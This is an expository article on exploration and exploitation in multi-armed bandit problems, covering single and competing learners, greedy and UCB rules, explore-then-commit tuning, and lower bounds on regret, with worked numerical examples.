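# Exploration and exploitation in competitive multi-armed bandits with several learning agents

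## Bandit problems with one learner and with several

A multi-armed bandit problem is a model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser, or "learner", does not know. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay at different rates, and has to decide which to play. The learner finds out what an option's payoff is only by choosing it. Each choice therefore gives both a payoff and information, and the option with the highest immediate payoff is often not the most informative. Exploration means choosing an option for the information it gives, although another looks better, and exploitation means choosing the option that looks best.

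Medical trials prompted much of the early work on bandit problems, beginning with a 1933 paper by William Thompson. A doctor who wants to know which of two drugs works better has to give some patients the worse one. The same problem arises when news sites pick headlines, shops set prices, and radios choose frequencies. Most of the theory deals with a single learner. But shops and radios seldom operate alone, and another learner can change both the reward from an option and what there is to learn.

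### The problem for one learner

In the basic model in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a learner chooses among K options, called arms, over T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's own probability distribution. The learner does not know these distributions, which stay the same from round to round. An arm's mean is the average of its distribution, and its gap, written Δ, is the difference between the best mean and its own.

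Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The mean rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so the gap of B is 0.1. A learner that knew the means would play A in every round. One that sees only the rewards can easily be misled, because after ten rounds with each arm, B has the higher total reward about one time in four.

A learner is usually judged by its regret, the expected reward it loses over all rounds by not always playing the best arm. Regret equals T times the best mean, minus the learner's expected total reward. Measuring the learner against the best arm makes performance comparable between problems with high rewards and problems with low ones. In the example, each round on B adds 0.1 to the regret, so a learner that always played B would have a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds.

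The problem is hard because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it played. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, call this partial or bandit feedback and treat it as the defining feature of the problem. Some decisions give fuller feedback. An investor who buys one stock can look up the prices of all the others that evening, and so learns about every arm while playing only one. Similarly, a learner that can observe a second learner's results can see rewards from arms it did not play.

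Many models, especially those from economics, have no last round. They use a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that arrives t rounds from now by β to the power t. A steady reward of 1 per round is then worth 1/(1 − β) in total. This is 100 when β is 0.99, so that discount factor is roughly equivalent to a horizon of 100 rounds. Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, mention that β can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round.

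Economic models also tend to include the learner's beliefs. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis about an arm, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every reward. Suppose a learner thinks that an arm pays with probability 0.6 or 0.5 and considers the two equally likely. One payout raises the probability it assigns to 0.6 only from 0.50 to 0.55, and one round without a payout lowers it only to 0.44.

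Models of discovery use a starker version, in which a good arm pays now and then and a bad arm never does. One success then settles the matter, while each failure makes the learner a little gloomier. In the model of Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, a learner that believes with probability p that the arm is good revises p, after a failed trial, to

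p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + 1 − p),

where q is the chance that a good arm pays in one trial. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.3, the belief falls to 0.41 after one failure and to 0.33 after two. Such models usually pair this risky arm with a safe arm whose payoff the learner already knows, so that the only thing to decide is how long to go on trying.

### Rules for choosing arms

A learner needs a rule that turns its record of past rewards into the next choice. Five rules come up again and again.

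The greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. A Bayesian learner can also be greedy, by playing the arm with the highest expected mean under its current beliefs. In both cases, the learner never plays an arm that looks worse just to learn more about it.

Under the ε-greedy rule, a learner picks the arm that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all the arms, including that one. With two arms and ε at 0.1, it plays the arm that looks worse in one round out of twenty on average. The exploration rate ε is fixed in the basic rule, but some versions reduce it as the rounds go by.

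Explore-then-commit does all its exploration at the start. The learner plays every arm N times, then plays the arm with the highest average reward in all remaining rounds, regardless of later rewards.

Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, the learner calculates the highest mean reward that is plausible for each arm given the rewards so far, and plays the arm with the highest bound. Slivkins calculates the bound by adding √(2 ln T / n) to the arm's average reward, where T is the horizon and n is the number of times the learner has played the arm. With a horizon of 1,000, an arm that has averaged 0.5 over 100 plays has a bound of 0.87 and an arm that has averaged 0.6 over 400 plays has a bound of 0.79, so the learner plays the first arm, which it has tried less often.

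Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper, needs a prior. In each round the learner draws a mean reward for every arm from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. It therefore plays each arm with the probability it currently assigns to that arm being the best.

UCB and Thompson sampling adjust their exploration based on observed rewards. Explore-then-commit and methods with a fixed exploration rate set the amount of exploration in advance and spread it evenly over good and bad arms.

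### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

When there are two learners, how well a rule performs can depend on the rule the other learner follows. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a learner does in every situation it could meet. Models differ in how much a strategy contains. In Brânzei and Peres, a strategy names an arm for every possible record of the learner's own rewards and both learners' choices. In *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), it is a single number, the exploration rate, which the learner keeps for the whole game. When a model allows a narrower set of strategies, calling an outcome stable is a weaker claim, because the outcome has been tested only against switches to strategies in that set.

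As a small example, two shops sell the same product, and each sets a high or a low price. In each cell, the first number is the profit of the shop whose choice labels the row, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop prices high** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Shop prices low** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the rival. Against a high price the best response is a low one, since 4 beats 3, and against a low price it is again a low one, since 2 beats 1. A low price is therefore a dominant strategy: it is best whatever the rival does. (A weakly dominant strategy never earns less than any alternative and, against some choice of the rival's, earns more.)

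A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each learner, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no learner gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still leave every learner worse off than another outcome would. Here the only equilibrium is for both shops to price low, although both would earn more if both priced high. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

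A game can have an equilibrium without a dominant strategy. Suppose that if both shops set a low price, a price war leaves them with 0. The best response to a high price is still a low one, but the best response to a low price is now a high one. The game has two equilibria in which one shop sets a high price and the other a low one, and a third in which each shop picks its price by tossing a fair coin and earns 2 on average. A strategy that chooses at random like this is called a mixed strategy.

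Because bandit games run over many rounds, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that a learner would not want to carry out, such as playing a bad arm forever if a rival deviates from the equilibrium. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each learner's strategy to be optimal from every point in the game onward, given its beliefs, and those beliefs to follow Bayes' rule.

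### How one learner affects another

Two learners that cannot observe each other, and whose rewards do not depend on each other's choices, each face a one-learner problem, even if their arms are identical. Models of competition differ in what they add to this setup.

Brânzei and Peres give each of two learners a utility equal to its own total reward plus λ times the other's, with λ between −1 and 1. If Alice earns 6 and Bob earns 5, then at λ = −1 Alice's utility is 1 and Bob's is −1, so each cares only about the difference between their rewards. At λ = 0 the utilities are 6 and 5, and at λ = 1 both are 11. Each learner receives its full reward even when both play the same arm. After each round, a learner sees its own reward and the arm the other chose, but not the other's reward.

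What learners can observe of one another matters as much as their utilities. When they see both choices and results (perfect monitoring), learners who start with the same prior always hold the same belief, so one learner's failed trial lowers the other's belief as much as its own. Renault and colleagues study the case in which choices are public and results private. Two learners take turns choosing between a safe arm and a costly risky one, and each must infer the other's results from its choices. A learner that returns to the risky arm may have had a success, or may only be trying it once more. Leaving the risky arm is clearer evidence that a learner has had no success, because a learner that had succeeded would have no reason to leave. Each learner also knows that the other is drawing these inferences, and can choose an arm partly to influence them. These effects arise without competition,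 since each learner wants only its own reward.

*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) models a race in which several learners divide their effort between a routine project with a steady return and a research idea that may be good or bad. More effort on a good idea brings a breakthrough sooner, while a bad idea never produces one. The first breakthrough ends the game, with one payoff for the winner and another for the losers. The losers' payoff can represent a share in the credit or a market lost to a rival's patent. In the baseline model, all learners immediately see each other's effort and any breakthrough, so they share one estimate of the probability that the idea is good, and it falls while nobody succeeds.

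Firms often know less than that. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) studies companies that cannot immediately see when a competitor makes a breakthrough or quietly leaves a project that has proved hopeless. Such a company may keep working after a competitor has already succeeded, or finish first on a project that was not worth pursuing.

Learners can also interfere with each other by choosing the same arm. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, review models that grew out of radio, where the arms are channels and two devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time both fail. Learners who choose the same arm therefore all receive 0. With arms A and B from the example, two learners on separate arms earn a combined average of 1.1 per round, while two learners on A earn nothing. Regret in these models is usually the whole group's loss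 relative to the best assignment of learners to arms, so the learners share an aim even though they compete for arms.

Devices differ in what they can observe. Some detect both whether a collision occurred and what the channel would have delivered without it. Others observe their own reward and only one of these two facts. The most limited observe only their reward, so they cannot tell whether a zero came from a collision or from the arm itself. Arm A, for example, fails four times in ten even when no other learner is using it.

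Crowding can be milder, as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, where two foragers split a site's reward when both are there. They move along a line with a small known reward at one end and a larger, undiscovered one at the other. Exploring also takes travel time, which the ordinary bandit problem leaves out. Each forager learns from its own visits, and its rival's position affects what it earns but not its movement rule. In an extension, a forager that reaches the distant reward signals the other.

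The shops in the table affect each other more deeply. A high price earns 3 or 1 depending on what the rival charges, so its payoff has no fixed mean to learn. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), the payoff is u(k, k′), where k is the learner's own action and k′ is its opponent's. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) covers ordinary bandit algorithms that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such an algorithm observes the payoff of its own action and needs no information about whether it has an opponent. If the rival changes its price, the algorithm observes only that an arm's payoff has risen or fallen.

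Finally, learners may compete for the rounds in which they learn. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two firms, such as search engines, that face the same bandit problem. Users arrive one at a time and each picks a firm. The firm then picks an arm, such as a way of ranking results, and the user's experience is the reward. Each firm commits to a bandit algorithm before the first user arrives and wants to attract as many users as possible. It does not know in which rounds users chose its rival, and it sees only its own users' rewards, so when it loses a user it also loses a chance to learn.

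What users know also matters. In the version of the model Aridor and colleagues use for their theorems, users know the two algorithms and the prior but see no record of either firm's performance. In the version they use for simulations, users choose a firm by its reputation, which is the average reward of its most recent users.

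## How too little and too much exploration each fail

The greedy algorithm explores too little, and a learner with a fixed exploration rate eventually explores too much. In both cases, a lone learner's loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Both losses occur with arms A and B from the earlier example, which give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5.

### Getting stuck on the worse arm

A greedy learner tries each arm once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A returns 0 and B returns 1. A's average is then 0, while B's drifts towards 0.5 but always stays above 0 because B has returned 1 once. The learner therefore plays B in every remaining round, losing 0.1 in expected reward each time, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Averaged over all runs, regret after T rounds is at least 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T, or 200 over 10,000 rounds.

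The true figure is higher, because a learner can get stuck in other ways. There is also a 0.2 probability that the first trial of each arm returns 0. A learner that breaks ties at random then plays both arms until one returns a reward, and B does so first with probability 5/11. In that case A's average stays at 0 for good. This adds 0.09 to the probability of getting stuck and raises the minimum regret to 0.029T.

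More rounds do not help a stuck learner. They make its estimate of B very accurate, but its mistake is about A, which it no longer plays, so nothing it observes can correct the mistake.

More trials at the start help, but slowly. With ten trials of each arm, A returns ten zeros only about once in 10,000 runs, but the learner is also trapped if A's average ends up below a level that B's average never falls below. A averages 0.3 or less over ten trials with probability 0.055, and B's average stays at one third or above forever with probability 0.38. These events are independent, so this route alone traps about one learner in fifty.

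*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into the first general proof that greedy play fails. With N initial trials of each arm, the chance of getting stuck shrinks no faster than 1/√N until N is around 1/Δ², which is 100 for arms A and B. Beyond that point, it can fall exponentially. To be safe, a learner therefore needs hundreds of initial trials, which amounts to explore-then-commit.

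Their model describes a stream of customers, each of whom reads all earlier reviews, buys one of two products, leaves a review and never returns. No customer gains by trying a doubtful product for the benefit of later ones, so the crowd behaves like a single greedy learner. The proof also covers customers who are somewhat optimistic or pessimistic about products with few reviews. Pessimists do about as badly as unbiased customers. Optimists do better, and having a small share of them avoids most of the loss, because they keep buying the better product until everyone else can see from its reviews that it is better. In simulations with arms whose mean rewards were 0.55 and 0.45, the same gap as between A and B, Banihashem and colleagues found substantial failures within 1,000 rounds, and failures were more common when customers were less optimistic.

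A version of the result for Bayesian customers has a short proof. Suppose the customers share a correct prior under which one arm's expected mean is 0.1 higher than the other's. They play that arm until its expected lead falls to zero or below. Bayesian updating does not change the expected lead on average, so the lead when they first try the other arm, or at the end if they never do, still averages 0.1. In runs where they try the other arm, the lead at that moment is zero or negative. In the remaining runs it is at most 1. So the probability that they never try the other arm is at least 0.1, and in some of those runs the untried arm is the better one.

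Too little exploration can remain a problem even when each person makes several choices and so has a reason of their own to explore. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who make a fixed number of consecutive choices, such as users who try several prompts on an AI system. With two arms, random rewards and a small cost for each trial, regret still grows in proportion to T, whether people care about the total of their results, the best one or the worst one. But if payoffs never vary and each person keeps the better of two results, the first person tries both arms and everyone afterwards knows which is better.

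### Exploring at a fixed rate

An ε-greedy learner cannot get stuck in this way, because it never stops trying either arm. Its estimate of A eventually approaches 0.6, and it exploits A. But with ε at 0.1, it also keeps playing B in 5% of rounds indefinitely. Each of those rounds reduces expected reward by 0.1, so the learner loses 0.005T from exploration alone, or 50 over 10,000 rounds. It loses more in the early rounds when B still looks better and it exploits B. A learner that always picks at random plays B half the time and loses 0.05T, or 500.

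By this measure, even crude exploration does better than none. Greedy play loses at least 0.02T, and exploration would not lose that much until its rate reached 0.4.

The later trials of B are wasteful. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has played B about 500 times and A about 9,500 times, and the gap between their averages is typically more than four standard errors. A is almost certainly the better arm, yet the learner still plays B in one round out of twenty and will lose another 50 units of reward over the next 10,000 rounds.

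### Why adaptive rules lose so much less

Greedy play and a fixed exploration rate both lose a constant amount per round on average. A greedy learner's chance of being stuck on the worse arm hardly changes after the early rounds, so its expected loss keeps growing with each round. A learner with a fixed exploration rate explores just as often as evidence against the worse arm builds up, whereas an adaptive rule plays that arm less and less.

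With a horizon of 10,000, UCB adds a bonus of √(18.4/n) to the average of an arm played n times. After one failed trial, A's upper bound (its average plus the bonus) is 4.3, so the learner is certain to try A again. Once the averages have settled near the true means, the learner stops playing B when B's bound drops below 0.6, which happens when its bonus drops below 0.1. That takes at most about 1,840 plays of B, for a total regret of 184. With a horizon a hundred times as long, it takes about 2,760 plays.

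| Rounds | Greedy, at least | ε = 0.1, exploration alone | Always random | UCB, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 500 | 184 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 230 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 276 |

The UCB figures rise by 46 for every tenfold increase in rounds, which is what growth in proportion to log T means.

The logarithm comes from a trade-off that Banihashem and colleagues made explicit. They let the width of the confidence bounds depend on a parameter η, so that a larger η means more optimism about arms with few trials. Leaving out constants, the regret of optimistic learners is at most about

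T · e^(−η) + η/Δ.

The first term is the loss from getting stuck, and the second is the loss from checking the worse arm often enough to avoid getting stuck. For any fixed η, the first term grows in proportion to T. If η = ln T, the first term stays constant and the second grows like log T. A modest increase in exploration thus greatly reduces the chance of getting stuck, and no rule that works across all such problems can make the total loss grow more slowly than order log T.

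Over a short horizon the ranking can change, as the first row of the table suggests. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret of greedy play into a part that grows with T, from runs stuck on a worse arm, and a part from learning that does not. They then altered the greedy rule to score each arm as if it had already had some extra successes and trials. With one extra success in one extra trial, A's score after a first failure is 0.5 instead of 0. B's score starts at 1 but eventually falls to 0.5, and the learner then tries A again. Larger adjustments make the regret from stuck runs fall exponentially but increase the regret from learning. In simulations, well-chosen adjustments matched or beat Thompson sampling. The formulas come from a limiting case in which the adjustments grow large and the gaps shrink. The altered rule is greedy only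 in form, since the extra successes make the learner return to arms that a plain greedy learner would drop.

Aridor and colleagues also simulated each rule without competition, on ten arms over 2,000 rounds. In the long run, Thompson sampling did best, 5% exploration came second and greedy play came last. But when they drew the arms' means uniformly from 0.25 to 0.75, greedy play had higher recent rewards early on in most runs, which matters to firms competing for users.

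### What the failures look like from outside

Few runs of the greedy algorithm on arms A and B have a regret near the average of 200. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner stuck on B from the start has a regret of about 1,000, while one that settles on A straight away has almost none. With a fixed exploration rate of 0.1, regret varies little between runs. The number of exploratory plays of B has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 22, so in most runs exploration adds between 45 and 55 to the regret.

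The split becomes more extreme when the arms are further apart. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives the example of arms that pay with probability 0.9 and 0.1. With probability 0.81, the learner has no regret after the first trials, and with probability at least 0.01, it misses the better arm. Someone who watched twenty runs could easily conclude that greedy play was perfect. But a run that misses the better arm loses 0.8 per round, or 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, so the average loss is at least 80.

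When the arms' average rewards are closer, failure is easier to see in a large sample. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) reports 10,000 simulations of three arms with average rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Thompson sampling's average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but the greedy algorithm's does not, because in some runs it keeps choosing the second or third arm.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, used these patterns to diagnose learners whose rule they did not know. They gave language models from 2023 a bandit problem with one arm that had a mean reward of 0.6 and four that had 0.4. They could afford only 10 or 20 runs of 100 rounds for most setups, and total reward over so few rounds was too noisy to separate good learners from bad ones. Instead, they measured how often a model never chose the best arm again after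 a certain round, which they called a suffix failure, and how evenly it still spread its choices over all the arms late in a run. In a longer test of 500 rounds, GPT-4 with a basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs, much as a greedy learner would. Some other setups failed in the opposite way and never narrowed their choices down. For comparison, they ran ε-greedy with different exploration rates and found that changing the rate could reduce one kind of failure but increase the other.

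### When greedy play works

Greedy play can get stuck on a worse arm when pulling that arm gives the learner no information about the others. In some problems, though, the learner can estimate one arm's mean by pulling another. Suppose the learner knows that the means of A and B add up to 1.1. If it is stuck on B, it will see B's average approach 0.5, work out that A's mean is 0.6, and switch to A.

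Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, turned this into an exact condition for problems with a finite list of possible reward patterns. Greedy play succeeds, with regret growing only like log T, if knowing the mean of any worse arm is enough to rule that arm out as the best. They call this property self-identifiability. Otherwise there is a "decoy", a pattern that agrees with the truth about some worse arm's mean but makes that arm the best. For example, when the learner knows nothing that links A and B, a world in which A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.5 is a decoy. Playing B gives the same results in that world as in the real one. Whenever a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each arm has a positive chance of playing the decoy's best arm forever, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The proof guarantees only that this chance is above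 zero, so it can be very small.

Knowing something about the structure of the rewards is often not enough to make up for too little exploration. A shop might know that its profit follows a hump-shaped curve as its price rises, and how steep the curve is, but not where it peaks. If it charges slightly less than the best price, its profit also fits a slightly lower curve that peaks at the price it is charging. Slivkins and colleagues found misleading alternatives like this for almost all instances of several standard structures, including rewards that are linear in an arm's features and rewards that differ little between similar arms.

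When self-identifiability holds, the greedy algorithm's success is little evidence of its merit, because regret also provably grows more slowly than T under any rule that stops playing an arm once the data have determined its mean and shown it to be inferior.

Greedy play does better when circumstances change from round to round. Suppose a news site rates each article by a weighted sum of features, such as length and topic, with the same unknown weights for every article. If the features on offer vary enough, the site learns about all the weights whichever article it shows, so it can judge articles it has not shown. Slivkins and colleagues proved that self-identifiability always holds in such a problem if each arm's features vary in every direction, even slightly. Earlier work had established a regret bound of roughly √T/σ, where σ is the size of the random variation in the features, so the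 guarantee weakens as the variation shrinks. Even with this variation, greedy play usually fails if the learner knows only that similar articles do similarly well with similar readers, because results from one article then reveal little about a very different one.

A very large number of arms can also make greedy play work, for a different reason. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) analyses a version that plays one arm while its average stays high, then moves on to the next. The learner will probably never find the best arm, but among many arms, one is likely to be nearly as good and never have a bad enough run to be dropped. For rewards of 0 or 1, when enough of the arms are likely to be near the top, regret over T rounds with K arms, averaged over the prior, is at most about √T or T/K, whichever is larger. Over 10,000 rounds,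 it takes about 100 arms to bring this bound down to 100. With two arms the bound is 5,000, which is too large to be useful.

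## How horizon, reward gaps and tolerated error set the right amount

Explore-then-commit is the easiest rule for working out how much exploration is worthwhile, because a single number, the trials per arm, describes how much it explores.

### The best number of trials

With two arms, a learner that tries each arm m times loses regret in two ways. It plays the worse arm m times during the trials, which costs mΔ. It then has T − 2m rounds left, and if it has committed to the worse arm it loses Δ in every one of them. Its regret is therefore

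mΔ + (T − 2m)Δ × (probability of choosing wrongly).

Arms A and B give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so a single reward has a variance of 0.24 for A and 0.25 for B. After m trials of each arm, the difference between A's average reward and B's has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of √(0.49/m), or 0.7/√m. If this difference is roughly normally distributed, the probability that B has the higher average is about Φ(−√m/7), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. That is 7.7% after 100 trials of each arm and 0.9% after 275.

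Each extra trial of B adds 0.1 to the first part of the regret and reduces the second. The best m is the point where the increase and the reduction are equal.

| Horizon | Best m | Chance of committing to B | Regret | Share of rounds spent on trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 7.7% | 16 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 275 | 0.9% | 36 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 475 | 0.09% | 57 | 1% |

A learner with a hundred times as many rounds should run less than five times as many trials, because the chance of a mistake falls roughly exponentially with m, the number of trials per arm. The exact choice of m matters little near the best value. Over 10,000 rounds, any m between 200 and 400 keeps regret at 42 or below. Running too few trials raises regret more than running too many. Regret is about 160 with 50 trials per arm and 100 with 1,000.

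These figures are well below the 184 that UCB can lose over 10,000 rounds, but the comparison is unfair to UCB, because 184 is an upper limit and UCB does not need the gap as an input. A learner can calculate that 275 trials are best only if it already knows that one arm is better by 0.1.

### Small gaps and unknown gaps

If B's reward probability is 0.55 instead, the gap halves. Over 10,000 rounds, the best m then rises from 275 to about 650, and regret rises from 36 to 47. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps, with A's reward probability fixed at 0.6.

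| Gap | Best m | Regret | Regret from picking at random throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 24 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 275 | 36 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 650 | 47 | 250 |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | 51 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 1,550 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,670 | 4.8 | 5 |

Over 10,000 rounds, a reward gap of 0.001 between two arms is not worth resolving. Finding the better arm with a 1% chance of error would take about 2.6 million trials of each, while playing the worse arm in every round would lose only 10 units of reward. The best possible exploration saves 0.2 units compared with choosing an arm by coin toss each round.

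Regret is highest at intermediate gaps, which are large enough for mistakes to matter but too small to detect quickly. Over T rounds, the worst gap is about 3/√T and gives a regret of about √T/2. With a million rounds, the regret is about 500 at the worst gap, 0.003, and 78 at a gap of 0.1.

A learner that does not know the gap must choose a single m for every possible gap. Too many trials are wasteful if the gap is large, but too few leave a high chance of error if it is small. Over 10,000 rounds, the best compromise is about 115 trials per arm, which limits regret to about 115 whatever the gap. *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation* (2018) proves that the worst-case regret of any such rule grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T for a learner that knows the gap. If the learner does not know the horizon either, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, because a fixed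 number of trials leaves a fixed chance of committing permanently to the wrong arm.

The way out is to let the results decide when to stop exploring. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out how much this helps for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. Over long horizons, regret is about c · ln T / Δ, and the constant c depends on what the learner knows and what it may do:

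| | Fixed number of trials, then commit | Alternate until the evidence suffices, then commit | Never commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Gap unknown | no good choice | 4 | 2 |

Committing doubles the regret in both rows, even when the learner commits at the best moment. When the gap is unknown, this happens because a learner that has sampled both arms equally before committing may have overrated one and underrated the other. A learner that never commits keeps playing the better arm and soon knows its mean almost exactly, so only its estimate of the other arm remains uncertain.

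The constants apply only to long horizons. In Garivier and colleagues' simulations with a reward gap Δ of 0.2, the rule that explores until the evidence is strong enough and then commits to an arm did very well over short horizons. It fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10.

### Lower limits on regret

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed how slowly regret can grow on a given problem. Their bound covers every learner whose regret, on every problem of the type considered, grows more slowly than any power of T. For such a learner, regret divided by ln T eventually reaches at least

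the sum, over all worse arms, of Δ / kl(μ, μ*),

where μ is the arm's mean and μ* is the best mean. The divergence kl(μ, μ*) measures how much evidence one play of the arm gives, on average, against the possibility that its mean is really μ*. For arms that pay 0 or 1,

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For B this is 0.0204, so the learner has to play B about 49 ln T times and its regret is about 4.9 ln T.

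The argument compares two cases. In the actual case, B gives a reward with probability 0.5. In the hypothetical case, that probability is slightly above 0.6 and B is the best arm. If the learner plays B n times in the actual case and then drops it, the same results could have occurred in the hypothetical case with probability roughly e^(−0.0204n). Dropping B in the hypothetical case loses reward in proportion to T, so n has to grow like ln T / 0.0204 to keep the expected loss small.

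The condition on the learner is needed because a learner that always plays A has no regret when A is best. The bound describes the limit as T grows, and at practical horizons learners can have less regret than it gives. For horizons of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the bound is 34, 45 and 56, while the best explore-then-commit rule has regret of 16, 36 and 57. Part of that rule's advantage comes from knowing the gap, but Garivier and colleagues pointed out that learners without this knowledge also fall below the bound in experiments. Balsubramani (2026) tested this in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, using published data such as movie ratings. Algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins bound in the limit had less regret than the bound at every horizon tested, so the bound overestimates the exploration needed in practice.

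A second limit is that, for a given horizon T, every learner with K arms has some problem on which its regret is at least of order √(KT). This is because a learner that plays each arm T/K times can barely detect gaps of √(K/T), and missing a gap of that size for T rounds adds about √(KT) to its regret.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, consider a learner that explores K arms for T rounds and then recommends one. They show that on some problem the recommended arm's mean falls short of the best by at least √(K/T)/20 on average. If the learner recommends the arm it played in a randomly chosen past round, the expected shortfall is exactly the regret divided by T, so regret must reach at least √(KT)/20 on some problem. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 7 for two arms and 50 for a hundred. The regret of rules such as UCB is within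 a constant or slowly growing factor of √(KT).

Regret on any fixed problem can grow like ln T while the worst regret across all problems grows like √T, because the worst problem changes with the horizon.

### How many trials make a learner sure

Some learners mainly aim to end up with the right arm, which researchers call best-arm identification. A company testing face creams, an example from Bubeck and colleagues, does not mind much how the test products perform if it ends up selling the best one. The natural measure for this aim is the error probability δ, the chance that the arm the learner finally declares best is not the best.

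If A and B get equal numbers of trials, the normal approximation gives m = 49z², where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves probability δ in one tail.

| Error probability | Trials per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 133 |
| 1% | 265 |
| 0.1% | 468 |
| 0.01% | 678 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerated error δ requires about 200 more trials of each arm, so the number of trials grows roughly like log(1/δ). It also grows like 1/Δ², where Δ is the reward gap. When arm B's mean reward is 0.55, an error of 1% requires about 1,055 trials of each arm.

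A learner can save trials by stopping when the evidence is strong enough. If it knows that the gap is 0.1 and only has to find out which arm is better, Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s reaches an error of 1% after about 110 trials of each arm on average. As the tolerated error δ shrinks, the average number of trials approaches a quarter of what a test with a fixed number of trials needs.

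With more arms, giving each arm equal trials wastes rounds on clearly bad ones. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which divides the rounds into K − 1 phases and drops the arm with the lowest average after each phase. The expected shortfall of the final choice is about exp(−cT/(H ln K)), where c is a constant and H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the worse arms. The arms closest to the best therefore account for most of the difficulty.

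A learner that minimises regret also tolerates some chance of error, but the horizon determines how much. A mistake adds more regret when more rounds remain, so the best explore-then-commit rule in the first table has a 7.7% chance of error over 1,000 rounds and 0.09% over 100,000.

### Why very low regret slows identification

Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that splits its plays equally between A and B has a regret of 500 and a chance of less than one in 10^20 of naming the wrong arm. The learner with 275 trials of each has a regret of 36 but names the wrong arm in nearly one run in a hundred. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. If a learner's regret grows like ln T on every problem, the expected shortfall of the arm it finally recommends cannot fall faster than some power of 1/T, whereas with equal trials it falls exponentially.

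The proof relies on the chance of a long run of zeros. Suppose a third arm pays with probability 0.4, and consider an alternative problem in which A never pays. A learner with low regret must stop playing A in that problem after about c ln T plays, for some constant c. In the original problem, the probability that A returns only zeros over that many plays is 0.4^(c ln T), which equals T^(−0.92c). If the third arm also returns only zeros, the learner has identical records for the best and worst arms, and under at least one ordering of the arms it fails to recommend the best one at least half the time.

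The theorem requires at least three arms and applies when T is large. Bubeck and colleagues also found that over short and moderate horizons, a UCB rule can identify a good arm better than equal trials. With 100 arms and 1,000 rounds, equal trials give each arm only ten plays, while UCB gives more plays to the arms that could still be the best.

Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, derived a version for any fixed horizon. Consider all K-armed problems with rewards between 0 and 1 and gaps of at least Δ. If a learner's regret is at most φ(K − 1)/(8Δ) on all of them, its error probability on some of them is at least e^(−φ)/4. This bound has limited practical effect for two arms. At a gap of 0.1, a regret of 36 corresponds to φ = 28.8, and the lower bound on the error probability is below one in a trillion. The result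 does establish that if the error probability falls exponentially with the horizon, regret has to grow in proportion to the horizon.

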